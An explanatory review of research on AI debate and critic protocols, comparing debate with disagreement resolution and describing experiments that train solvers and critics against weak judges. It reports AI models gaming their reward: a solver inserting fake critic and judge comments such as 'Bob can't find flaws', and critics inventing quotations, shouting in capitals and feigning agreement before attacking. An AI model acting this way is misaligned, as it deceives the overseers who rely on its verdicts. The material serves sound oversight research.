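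In the debates, each advocate defended its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, an advocate could adopt the other's answer after listing the points in dispute and judging who had the better argument on each. In a third condition, the judge read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's work. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

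| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger advocate's first answers | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advocates, test and judge, and in eight of them the difference was statistically clear. Much of the gap arose because debate did badly. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge picking at random would have scored 50%.

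Disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than always taking the stronger advocate's first answer, which anyone with benchmark results for both models could do. To check that their finding did not depend on one advocate being stronger, Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each advocate was right about half the time. Always taking one advocate's first answer would then score about 50%, while disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% and debate averaged 42.4%. Disagreement resolution therefore helped modestly in identifying the right answer.

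The advantage depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by their unaided scores on each test. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. A stronger judge may be able to use the conflict between two arguments, while a weak one mostly depends on the advocates to settle it correctly.

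### When the advocates' agreement is worth more than a verdict

Jiang and colleagues' theorem turns this idea into a comparison of probabilities. Let *T* be the chance that the advocates end up agreeing on the right answer, *A* the chance that they agree on the wrong one, and *D* the chance that they still disagree. Let *j* be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when they disagree. If the judge accepts every agreement, its accuracy is *T* + *jD* with disagreement resolution and *j* with debate. Since *T* + *A* + *D* = 1, letting the advocates converge is better when

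*T*/(*T* + *A*) > *j*.

The advocates' agreements must be right more often than the judge's verdicts. For a very weak judge, *j* is about 1/2, so the agreements only have to be right more than half the time.

The proof relies on calibration, which is how well an advocate's confidence matches its accuracy. Let *β* be the average squared difference between an advocate's confidence in its answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The proof gives *T* ≥ 1 − 8*β*, which beats a coin toss only if *β* is below 1/16. In the experiment, advocates were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so *β* was between 0.07 and 0.14 when they held the right answer and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they held the wrong one. Both ranges are above 1/16, so the guarantee did not apply to these models, and the case for convergence depends on the measured accuracy.

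### How often the advocates agreed on the wrong answer

The agreement trap, in which both advocates end on the wrong answer, was common. The advocates reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and more than 200 of those agreements were wrong. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to check the shared reasoning and could overrule the advocates, but it accepted 605 of the agreements. Together with the judge's accuracy, the agreement and acceptance counts imply that GPT-4o and Claude fell into the trap on about 40% of questions, and GLM and Kimi on 28% to 32%.

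In each of these cases, one advocate had started with the right answer. The table, calculated from the researchers' breakdown of the advocates' moves, shows how often each model gave up its current answer in a turn.

| Advocate | Switched when wrong | Switched when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

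GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions were no evidence of which answer was correct. Kimi was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which helps to explain why its pair did better than the stronger model in the pair did alone.

Whether two models agree on the right answer can depend on when each one switches. In one puzzle, Claude and GPT-4o had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and identify the correct intermediate result. Claude chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o chose 6. On the first turn each adopted the other's answer, with Claude calling its own correct solution "overly complex". On the second turn both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 and Claude kept it, pointing out that GPT-4o's sum, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the numbers. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the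 first turn, the two would have agreed on 6 and the discussion would have ended.

An agreement reached after a dispute should therefore count for less than one that was there from the start. More than a third of these later agreements were wrong, far above the 1/7 that was enough to justify an objection in the earlier example. Nobody would need to invent the objection, because one advocate had already argued for the other answer. A designer could show the judge that abandoned argument, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

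The researchers left out every question on which the advocates agreed from the start, so their results do not show whether advocates who agree should be made to disagree.

They also assumed that the advocates follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten both protocols. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because the judge accepts nearly anything the two advocates agree on, so a dishonest advocate would only have to persuade its partner. GPT-4o readily dropped right answers, which suggests that this could be easy. In a debate with fixed sides, the honest advocate would at least keep objecting.

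### Competition, consensus and collaboration

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes debates in which pairs of models checked whether GPT-4's responses contained errors. In the competitive version, the two models defended opposite verdicts on every response, even if they had first agreed. In the consensus-seeking version, they revised their verdicts towards agreement. In the collaborative version, they debated only if their first verdicts differed. Each model then defended its own verdict but had to concede the other's good points and name a weakness in its own argument.

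Competitive debate improved when the researchers skipped it for responses on which the first verdicts agreed, which is close to a direct test of forced disagreement. Even with this change, competitive debate scored below the collaborative version for every pair of models.

F2, the score they emphasised, gives extra weight to catching errors, so it can be high even when a judge rejects many correct responses. On one task, 87 of 140 responses contained an error, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored 0.89, about as high as the best protocols. The published scores are detailed enough to recover the verdicts on that task for the setup in which GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were the advocates and GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

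| Method | Wrongful acceptances (of 87) | Wrongful rejections (of 53) | Right verdicts (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 2 | 44 | 94 |
| Competitive debate | 31 | 28 | 81 |
| Consensus-seeking | 1 | 48 | 91 |
| Collaborative | 0 | 48 | 92 |

Competitive debate was the least accurate method tested, but it rejected far fewer sound responses than the others, probably because a debater always defended them. The collaborative version gave one more correct verdict than the consensus-seeking version. GPT-4o-mini alone scored higher than both, mostly because it rejected nearly every response.

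When Chen and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4o-mini as advocates, every kind of debate had a lower average F2 than a single copy. They also found that when consensus-seeking advocates disagreed, the answer they settled on depended little on which of them was right, much as with GPT-4o in the other experiment.

Their theory ranks collaboration first and competition last, but this ranking depends partly on the definitions. They assign competition the worst outcome that its incentives allow, in which the arguments carry no information and the judge ignores them, and assign the other two protocols their best. The proof shows that competition guarantees no benefit, which is weaker than showing that it usually does worse.

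### Telling agents how much to disagree

A designer can adjust how readily an agent objects instead of choosing between opposition and agreement. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) introduced one of the first systems to do this. The paper argued that once a model is confident in an answer, it rarely finds new ideas by reflecting on it. It had agents argue "tit for tat" before a judge and reported that good results required a modest level of opposition.

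*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with GPT-3.5. An "angel" agent answered a question, and a "devil" agent disagreed. The final answers were less accurate on average than the angel's first answers, because the devil also attacked correct answers.

They then told the agents to agree with each other a certain percentage of the time. Raising that percentage improved the method's accuracy by about 15% on 376 medical exam questions. On a larger set of medical questions, setting it to 90% moved the method from worst to best of the seven they compared. An agent told to agree 90% of the time still has to choose when to object, which makes it more like a free critic than a devil's advocate.

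More disagreement helped on 50 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, reversing the pattern. The break-even rule would predict this, since the obvious answer to a trick question is often wrong, so an objection is more likely to be justified. But with only 50 puzzles, the result is imprecise. The best setting for medical questions also worked for GPT-4 but not for another model, Mixtral, so designers would have to find the right level of disagreement for each model and task.

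Such instructions can also have almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues told one advocate either to seek agreement or to resist it during disagreement resolution. The judge answered 84 to 86 of 126 science questions correctly, compared with 85 under the normal instructions.

A wrong objection can still be useful if it breaks a unanimous majority. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took questions that four small open models had each answered correctly alone, and asked them again with a prompt showing one to nine earlier participants all choosing the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer, especially when they had been less confident in their own. Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer reduced this conformity, clearly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and less in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with.

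The dissenter supplied no correct information, so it must have helped by weakening the majority's influence. That works only if the model already knows the right answer, and the experiment included only questions whose answers it knew. A dissenter may not be necessary, because Zhu and colleagues also reduced conformity by replacing the repeated answers with one sentence reporting what everyone had chosen.

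Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built a medical system in which a dissenting agent steps in when other agents agree too easily. A moderator first rates the difficulty of the case, and the dissenter has more freedom in harder cases. It asks gentle questions if the others are moving toward agreement with little evidence, and challenges them openly if they agree quickly and uncritically. In intermediate cases, the discussion can end after two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement.

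In two earlier medical systems, agents settled on an answer without real discussion in 61% to 89% of difficult questions. The new system cut this to 17% on one set of questions and 11% on another. But agreement without real discussion was a poor sign of error. In one set, one of the earlier systems agreed this way on 64.0% of all questions and on 61.9% of those it got wrong.

Across nine sets of medical questions, the new system was on average 12.7 points more accurate than the best single model, DeepSeek-R1. This comparison does not isolate the dissenter's effect, because the system also added a moderator, teams of specialists and several rounds of discussion. The questions were also unusually favourable to dissent, because the model on which Wang and colleagues built the system answered only about 28% of them correctly by itself. The same dissenter might do harm on routine cases, where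 most answers the models agree on are right.

### Debating only when the first answers differ

Many recent systems use disagreement to decide when a debate is worth the computation. In *S²-MAD* (2025), agents compare their views with those of others before joining a discussion, and stop once all the views match. *HCP-MAD* (2026) sends only unresolved questions to a debate between two different models. The debate ends if they agree, and the question goes to a further stage if they keep swapping answers or neither changes its answer. That rule could have ended the discussion of the number puzzle just before the two models agreed on the right answer, because they had already swapped answers twice.

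Debating only some questions can greatly reduce computation. *iMAD* (2025) uses a classifier to check a single model's answer for signs of hesitation and starts a debate only if it finds them. On one set of medical questions, this used 68% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than debating every question, and was more accurate.

The classifier did less well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident. It started a debate that corrected an error on 3.4% of questions but skipped one that would have helped on another 3.5%, so it missed about half of the useful debates.

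*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, debating only uncertain questions takes less computation than debating all of them and is more accurate on average than relying on one lead model. This does not show that selective debate is as accurate as debating every question, which is the comparison that matters for errors the models share. Researchers also haven't settled how such discussions should end. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most designs had followed convention in adopting features such as a final vote, without systematically comparing alternatives.

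Shared errors limit how accurate a system can be if it holds debates only when answers differ. In the earlier example of two advocates who are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% of questions, so the system skips those debates. Both are wrong on 12% of all questions, so accuracy can't exceed 88% even if every debate ends with the right answer.

Chen and colleagues calculated that in their error-detection tasks, even a perfect judge, who always sided with the right model when two differed, would have removed only between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Both models made the remaining 23% to 82%. A designer could use part of the savings to check a random sample of agreed answers and estimate how many of these shared errors get through.

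## Training AI critics to object

The models in the AI debates described so far kept the habits they had when the experiment began. A critic that finds nothing wrong with a program will often say so if its instructions allow it. Training can remove that habit because it reinforces behavior that earns reward, and a critic in a zero-sum debate earns more reward when the judge rejects the answer.

The break-even rule shows how this reward conflicts with what the designer wants. If wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally bad, the designer gains *qb* − (1 − *q*)*a* from an average objection, where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *b* is the added chance that the judge rejects it if it is wrong, and *a* is the added chance that the judge rejects it if it is right. A critic rewarded for rejections gains *qb* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The critic therefore benefits from misleading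 the judge about a right answer, which hurts the designer, and it has a reason to object to everything, including answers it agrees with.

### The training loop

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested what a critic learns from this reward. They used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the answer key out of the debates so they could later check the judge's decisions against it. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the critic could at the start, but the critic soon overtook it.

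Each round of training went as follows.

1. The model, acting as the solver, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. It loses reward if it exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver receives its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic 1 − *r*.
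4. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. About half of each batch trains the model as a solver and half as a critic.

Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the critic had been told to find flaws "even if the solution is correct". Readers in the false-balance experiments were given no such warning. Kenton and colleagues did not test the judge without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

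### What the critic did for the solver

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and also with the answer key in place of the judge.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison used three runs without a critic and four with one.

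The critic made more difference after accuracy peaked. Accuracy then stayed close to its highest level with the critic, but fell without it even as the solver's reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one would judge from the two extra points alone.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

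MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* counts the right solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts, and *FN* the right ones it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 65 of 70 right solutions and 10 of 30 wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.63. If the solver then learns to fool the judge into accepting 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, its average reward rises to 0.94 and the coefficient falls to 0.29. This pattern appeared without a critic, but the coefficient held steady for much longer with one.

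One problem from late in training without a critic shows how the solver fooled the judge. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? The solver answered 2⁷ = 128, assuming that any of the first seven letters may be left and that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704.

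The solver followed its wrong answer with invented comments from a critic and a judge, including "Bob can't find flaws", and the real judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the runs with a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

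### How critics stopped conceding

One of the critic's two prompts told it to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and described misleading the judge as a failure in that role. The other told it never to suggest that a solution was correct. If the critic found no mistake, it was supposed to point out the part that most needed checking, which a critic can do without lying.

The prompt made no difference to what the critics learned. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, and those given the honest prompt had become as adversarial as the rest. Allowing critics to agree therefore has little effect if the reward still favours objecting.

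A small incentive was enough to make the critics quibble. They learned to complain about ambiguous wording, for example that a problem did not say whether its numbers were real or complex. These complaints seldom won most of the judge's eight votes, but changing a single vote raised the critic's reward by 0.125, while conceding added nothing.

Kenton and colleagues also allowed draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training without a critic. They do not report how they scored a draw or how often the players chose one. The runs suggest that allowing players to agree can remove the benefit of having a critic, but they cannot show whether a different scoring rule would have worked.

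Many of the trained critics' objections were sound. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, and it chose a value that was possible only if a certain cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real root at that value, so the value is impossible. The judge could check this objection, which was true, and ruled against the solver.

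In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe other critiques that relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can fit its attack to a finished solution, whereas the solver must prepare for any attack. The word limit kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics trained in debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

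Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's economic theory paper, *Constructive Vs Toxic Argumentation in Debates*, shows that the audience of a zero-sum debate learns the truth if the second speaker can only add information, but learns nothing if the second speaker can only obscure what the first revealed. The trained critics did some of both, pointing out real gaps in some solutions and casting doubt on sound steps in others.

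*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Models that caught more real bugs also reported more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than the model alone but more than people working without it. The researchers could not say which balance between catching real bugs and reporting imaginary ones would be best for training other models.

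### A judge that could barely reason

A more capable judge can dismiss some bluffs by working through the problem. To test a judge that can't do this, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words.

The critics became much less honest. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Their valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easy to sway, and its reliability fell faster than the standard judge's had. Having a critic still worked better than not having one.

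Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. The weakened judge stayed more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The judge also went back to looking at the mathematics. The rebuttals themselves weren't good arguments, since the solver answered the critic's capital letters and accusations with its own. Rebuttals didn't help with the standard judge, probably because it was already performing well.

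These results support letting the first advocate reply to a compulsory objection, as in the COVID-19 debates. A weak judge may not be able to tell whether a quotation is genuine until someone points to the original line. Software that checks quotations, like that used in the debates about stories, could also have shown the judge here which ones were genuine.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

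A critic may object to a right answer because it failed to identify the answer as right, or it may have identified it as right and objected anyway. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, though they did not directly measure why the critic objected. For this test, they froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key.

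In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Training a critic to oppose everything therefore probably deprived the judge of some useful judgements. A designer could recover them by separately asking the critic for its own verdict and rewarding it for accuracy.

In the other version, the critic earned reward for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, so it had to support right solutions and attack wrong ones. This is close to what a designer wants from a free critic, but the critic improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

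The reward for rejections may not fully explain the critic's behaviour, because even a critic with every reason to be truthful struggled to convince the judge of the truth. Changing the reward would remove the incentive to mislead, but a judge that ignores good arguments would still limit what the critic could achieve.

*ReCrit* (2026) uses the answer key to check a solution before and after a round of criticism, and assigns a different reward to each of the four possible outcomes. Correcting a wrong solution earns the largest reward, and spoiling a right one brings the largest penalty. Leaving a right solution alone earns a small reward, and leaving a wrong one uncorrected brings a small penalty. That penalty is small because a large one would teach the model to change answers blindly. Unlike 1 − *r*, this scheme rewards justified agreement, but it works only on problems with known answers.

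### Keeping the solver and discarding the critic

Kenton and colleagues respond to complaints about dishonest critics by pointing out that, after training, users see only the solver's first answer. The critic's purpose is to improve that answer, so the protocol is working as intended if the critic lies and the solver improves. In the blog post, they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

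A simple model supports part of this argument. Many training algorithms score each solution relative to other attempts at the same problem, so the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts. Suppose the judge alone gives right solutions an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7, a difference of 0.2. A critic that always objects, with the earlier values of *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, lowers these averages to 0.8 and 0.1. The difference rises to 0.7, which gives the solver a much clearer training signal to produce right solutions.

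In general, compulsory objections change the difference by *b* − *a*, so they help the solver learn whenever *b* is greater than *a*, even if wrong answers are rare. Someone who relies on the verdicts still needs *q* to be above the break-even point. If *q* is below it, the same critic could make verdicts less accurate on average and still help the solver learn.

The model may also explain why accuracy collapsed when critics had no word limit. If the critic wins every time, right and wrong solutions both earn almost no reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

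Kenton and colleagues' stress test is consistent with this. They told the solver to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The solver soon stopped following its instructions and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was about the same as in normal debates.

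The lawyer comparison is less convincing, because a critic that attacks a solution is more like a prosecutor, and neither kind of lawyer may forge a document. Kenton and colleagues admit that their critics fell short of the ideal.

The model also keeps what it learned as the critic after the critic is discarded, because the solver and the critic were one model with one set of weights. Half of its training rewarded it for defeating solutions by whatever means worked. In the same blog post, Kenton and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for getting round its users' intentions could make it generally more willing to do so. Rewarding it for invented quotations might have a similar effect. The experiment measured only accuracy in mathematics and the judge's reliability, so it does not show whether the solver became less honest elsewhere. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid most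 of this risk but would need twice the memory.

The defence also no longer applies if anyone uses the debate itself after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running full debates while the AI is in use, to catch bad behaviour. The critic's false objections could then mislead a judge whose verdict matters.

### A critic that praised before it attacked

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

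Wells and colleagues chose a solver and a critic because letting both debaters propose answers had produced too little real disagreement. The debaters often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. Elasky and colleagues had dropped a similar design early on because debaters rewarded only for their own final answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

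In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. It learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then to denounce it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. But the solver's accuracy on new questions kept rising.

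That last result fits the idea that a judge that wrongly marks down right answers can still teach the solver something, as long as it marks down wrong ones more. But the result comes from a single random seed, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues note that the model had nearly mastered the questions before training, and think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the word limits on critiques may have protected the judge from a similar decline.

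The critic's trick matters for any rule about concessions, because a critic that can take back its agreement without penalty can use agreement as a way to win. Making the first position final would prevent this, but a critic that found a bug late, as happened in the contest problem about trees, would have to keep endorsing the program. A better rule might let the critic change its mind and guarantee the solver a reply.

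### Does the critic need training at all?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked how much of the benefit comes from making the critic better at winning. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then used the judge's scores to select among them, without training any models.

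Selecting the best of *n* random samples imitates the pressure of training. If a solution is ranked *k*th from the bottom among 50, the chance of selecting it is

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

For the top solution, this is 2% when *n* is 1 and about 18% when *n* is 10. So Arcadia Alignment could increase the pressure on the solver and on the critic separately, for about $500 a problem.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic, with a smaller open model as judge, on 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The critic's instructions forbade it to concede. On the programming problems, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and adding the critic reversed the effect. A rebuttal helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

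An ordinary critique from a model told to object produced nearly all the benefit, and selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on average. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the strongest one made little difference except on programs with a rebuttal. Several ordinary critiques may therefore be a better use of computation than one very persuasive critique.

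One example suggests why persuasive critiques have both benefits and drawbacks. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two leaves, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and found no fault there, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strongest critique said the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

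Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the program does fail on the tree the critic picked. But the critic miscalculated the correct answer, which is 5. The first step reaches a leaf, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other leaf from there takes three more steps on average. The judge answered with a single word, so it had no room to check the critic's calculation. If the program had printed 5, the same calculation would have marked a correct answer as wrong.

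On another faulty program, even the strongest critic could not find a failing input. It offered a "concrete failing case", worked through it, and found that the program handled it correctly. The critics could not reason privately, so the judge saw their false starts.

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether critics need training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. The most likely explanation is that a solver in training can learn over thousands of steps what a fixed critic overlooks, while a solver in Arcadia Alignment's experiment can only pick from 50 existing solutions. If so, a fixed critic would be good enough for choosing among answers but would become less effective during long training. Arcadia Alignment accepts that stronger pressure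 on the solver might reveal a benefit from training the critic.

Neither experiment included a critic that could agree without losing reward. They show that compulsory objections can improve a solver, but not whether a critic that was free to agree would improve it more.

### Paying only for faults that someone confirms

*RLAC* (2025) keeps the compulsory objection but has an outside checker decide whether it succeeds. The critic must name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the checker confirms the fault and 0 if it does not, and the writer receives the opposite.

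A critic gains nothing here from capital letters or invented quotations, because it doesn't have to persuade a judge. As long as the checker is reliable, *a* is close to zero, as it is for other objections that a judge can check.

Before training, 65.3% of the facts in an eight-billion-parameter model's short biographies were correct. Training with the critic raised this to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used more than five times as many checks. The critic also helped models write better programs, and critics that learned during training were more effective than fixed ones. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion, in a setting where critics could not win by bluffing.

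This training works only if somebody can check the fault a critic reports, and no simple test can confirm that an essay's argument is weak. But a developer could require the critic to make its objection as checkable as the task allows, and withhold reward for the parts that nobody can confirm.

The prover-estimator protocol lets the opponent give probabilities instead of choosing a side. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two models to follow it on questions about long stories. They rewarded the opponent for accurate probabilities and had stronger models check the simplest claims. Training led to strategies that exploited the opponent's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find. But their models had only one billion parameters and sometimes failed to produce a valid probability,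 so the failure is weak evidence about what more capable models would learn.

### A payoff that allows agreement

The second game that Elasky and colleagues proposed in June 2026 keeps the judge but no longer rewards the critic for every rejection. The table compares how this game and the other two rules treat agreement.

| Rule | Agreeing with a right answer | Objecting to a right answer | Agreeing with a wrong answer |
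|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues: 1 − *r* | Usually a low reward | More reward if any vote changes | Usually a low reward |
| *RLAC*: a confirmed fault | Not allowed | Nothing | Not allowed |
| Elasky and colleagues' proposal | Nothing | A gain or a loss, depending on the verdict | A loss |

The team has not published exact amounts, but an example shows how the rule might work. Suppose the winner of a dispute gains 1 and the loser loses 1. The judge upholds 80% of objections to wrong answers and 20% of objections to right ones. If the advocates agree on a wrong answer, the judge notices 30% of the time, and each advocate then loses 1. For simplicity, assume the judge never rejects a right answer that both advocates support.

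Let *x* be the critic's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. The expected reward is 0.6*x* − 0.6(1 − *x*) for objecting and −0.3*x* for agreeing, so the critic does better by objecting only if *x* is above 0.4. A designer would want this from a free critic, which should object when it has real doubts and otherwise agree.

The rule rewards honest agreement only if the judge dismisses more than half of all false objections. If the judge upholds 60% of objections to right answers, objecting earns an average reward of 0.2 even when the critic is certain that the answer is right, and the critic will again object to everything. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge might have dismissed enough false objections, at least when they were quibbles, which rarely won a majority. The weakened judge might not have, because invented quotations could easily sway it.

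The solver's rewards could also encourage it to write correct solutions that look wrong, because a right answer earns nothing if the critic agrees with it but earns a reward if the critic disputes it and loses. Giving the solver a small reward for answers that the critic agrees with and that pass an independent check would reduce this incentive.

According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers have done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that moves a model towards the right one. Penalising both advocates avoids the choice but gives neither any guidance on what to do instead. It also works only if someone notices the error. A developer could mix in problems with known answers and apply the penalty to those, in the hope that the advocates become more careful on the rest.

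Elasky and colleagues do not appear to have published results from training with this payoff by early December 2026. The nearest evidence is Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with draws, which were discouraging, but without knowing their scoring rule we cannot tell whether those advocates were penalized for agreeing on a wrong answer.
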